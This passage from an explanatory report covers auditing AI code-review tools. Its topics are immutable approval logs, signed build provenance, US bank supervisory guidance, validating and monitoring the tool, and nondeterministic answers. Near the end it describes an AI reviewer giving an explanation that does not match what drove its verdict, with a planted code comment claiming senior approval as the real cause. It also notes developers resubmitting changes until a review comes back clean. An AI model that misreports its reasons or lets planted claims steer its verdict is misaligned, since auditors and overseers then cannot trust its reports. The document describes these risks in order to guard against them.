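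EY, another accounting firm, reads the guidance as requiring evidence of how AI shaped a judgement, not only of the final output. For code review, the company could record whether the approver saw the tool's comments before or after writing their own, since the order can affect where people look in the code.

The log is good evidence only if nobody can rewrite it. A developer who can edit it could add an approval after an incident. The company should therefore let the pipeline add entries but not alter or delete them, and should deny developers' accounts access to the log's storage. The PCAOB has emphasised that auditors are responsible for judging whether electronic information is reliable, which includes testing the IT controls behind it.

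### Signed build records

The record identifies the source code that the engineer approved, but customers use a package that the pipeline built from that code. Somebody could swap the package after the approval. A signed build record, called provenance in the open specification SLSA, links the package to the source code.

1. The approval record identifies the code by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the content. Changing the timeout from three seconds to one would produce a different hash.
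2. The build system fetches that code, compiles it, and calculates a hash of the finished package.
3. It writes a statement containing both hashes and the build instructions, and signs it with a secret key that developers cannot use.
4. Before release, the pipeline checks the signature, confirms that the package matches its hash, and looks for an approval of the source hash. If any check fails, it refuses the package.

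An auditor can also compare every package running in production, rather than a sample, with the signed records. Any package without a matching record and approval needs an explanation.

Many teams merge a pull request by combining all its edits into a single new commit, which has a different hash from the version the reviewer approved. The code-hosting system then has to record which approved version the new commit came from.

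The signature doesn't show that the code is good or that the approver understood it. It also proves little if an attacker controls the build system, which will sign whatever it builds. It covers only what goes through the build. If the service reads its timeout from a separate settings file, or an agent with production permissions changes the live system directly, the signed package will still match. Settings need signed records too, and the company has to block direct access.

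### What bank supervisors expect

Before an approver relies on the tool's findings, someone has to test whether the tool works. US banks used to plan such tests around SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices.

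SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance would probably cover a bank's tree-based risk model, like those at Prime Video and Walmart, but not a language model that writes review comments. A score like Meta's, which is a probability from a language model, is harder to classify.

In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave its bank examiners a framework that mainly covers the excluded systems. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Under it, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can release changes might therefore need more testing than an advanced model that can only comment on them.

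The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may adapt their validation to models that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously. KPMG reports that federal regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones, so more guidance may follow. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have a new guide to the questions and documents their examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Regulators have given banks principles to follow but have not yet set an official pass mark for AI reviewers.

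### Validating the review tool

Although SR 26-2 leaves out language models, its methods are a sensible starting point for them. It recommends that a model be challenged by objective experts who have enough influence to get it changed. The team that built the review tool shouldn't be the only one to test it.

Back-testing means running the tool on past changes and comparing its output with what happened. The changes should be more recent than the tool's training data. An agent that can explore the repository might also find the later commit that fixed the fault, so testers need to give it a copy of the repository as it was on the day of the original review.

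The company can then run the tool in shadow mode, alongside its existing reviews. This reveals problems that old data may not show, such as missing inputs or slow responses. Measuring accuracy well takes time, though. A British financial firm with the average change volume and incident rate in the FCA's review would have about 32 incidents in three weeks. If the tool flagged the changes behind 21 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 48 to 80 per cent.

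Once the tool is in use, the company has to watch for drift. It can track how many changes the tool flags, how often people override it, and how many approved changes cause incidents. Incidents can take time to appear, so the company should also rerun a fixed set of changes with known faults. COSO describes a legal team whose tool for reading contracts got worse after a vendor updated the software that reads scanned pages. The team noticed the problem through quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. A fault could last almost three months between quarterly checks, while a daily run of the fixed set might catch it the next morning.

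A new model, prompt or threshold needs its own approval. Raising the threshold in the sample record from 0.25 to 0.35 would have let the timeout change skip human review. Before changing a threshold, the company can apply the new value to last quarter's scores and count the changes that would no longer go to a person, along with the incidents they caused. In a COSO example about automatic accounting entries, several people must approve a new threshold, and a sample of the results is then checked. In another, staff compare a retrained model side by side with the old one before it goes live. COSO also recommends that people who can configure an AI tool not approve its output.

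If a vendor runs the model, the company's auditor may be able to use a report from the vendor's auditor. For the report to count as evidence that the vendor's controls worked, AS 2201 requires it to include tests of how they operated. Such a report might show that the vendor tests each update before releasing it, but the company still has to test whether the model can find faults in its own payment code.

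### When the model gives a different answer

A language model usually generates text by choosing each next piece at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so two reviews of the same change can differ. This undermines the strongest type of audit test, in which the auditor repeats the work and compares the results. If the auditor reruns a review and gets a different answer, the difference doesn't prove that the original record is false.

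If an AI review tool can give different results for the same change, a developer can resubmit a faulty change until the tool finds nothing. If the tool flags the change in 80 per cent of runs, one submission has a 20 per cent chance of a clean review, but five independent submissions have a 67 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The company should log every run and keep each warning open until a person has dealt with it, even if a later run finds nothing.

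Companies can make an AI reviewer's answers more repeatable, though not necessarily correct, by fixing the model version and turning off random sampling. Small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can still change the answers, and a vendor may retire the old version before the audit. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep it as long as it likes, but it may have to accept a weaker model.

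If ordinary code applies the threshold to the recorded score, the auditor can at least repeat that step exactly. For example, if the threshold is 0.25, a change that scored 0.31 needed human review. This check can show that the company followed its policy, but not that 0.31 was a sensible score.

The auditor can judge the tool's scores and findings only over many changes. The company might run the tool five times on each of 100 planted faults and report how many it finds on average and how often its answer varies. COSO suggests that "control failure" may need a new definition for such systems, with acceptable ranges for several measures instead of a single pass or fail. The company and its auditor would have to agree on the ranges beforehand, or the company could choose ones that its tool happens to meet. An average can also hide a serious weakness, for example if a tool finds 90 of the 100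 planted faults but the ten it misses are all in the payment code.

### Written explanations as evidence

An AI reviewer can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, so filing it as the reason for the decision could mislead auditors. For example, the model might call the timeout change safe "because the tests cover it" when the deciding factor was a code comment claiming that a senior engineer had approved the edit.

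COSO recommends treating AI output as a claim that needs checking, and this works well for explanations. If the tool reports that the retry code reuses the transaction number, an engineer can check the file, and requiring the tool to quote the relevant lines makes the check quicker. The statement is useful if it is true, whether or not it influenced the verdict. However, a true statement can be irrelevant, and checking what the tool wrote won't reveal what it left out.

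Testers can also check whether the tool's stated reason affected its verdict. If the review lists the tests as the reason a change is safe, they can remove the tests and run the review 20 times. If the verdict rarely changes, the tests probably weren't the reason. They can then put the tests back, remove the comment about the senior engineer, and repeat the runs. This method only covers influences that someone thinks to test, and each one takes many runs because verdicts vary even when the input is the same.

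People, too, may not know or admit why they approved something. The standard deals with this partly by having the auditor check whether the person had the authority and competence to perform the control. An AI reviewer's authority can come from a policy that a named person has approved, but only test results can show its competence, so a well-written explanation in the file does not make up for missing validation.
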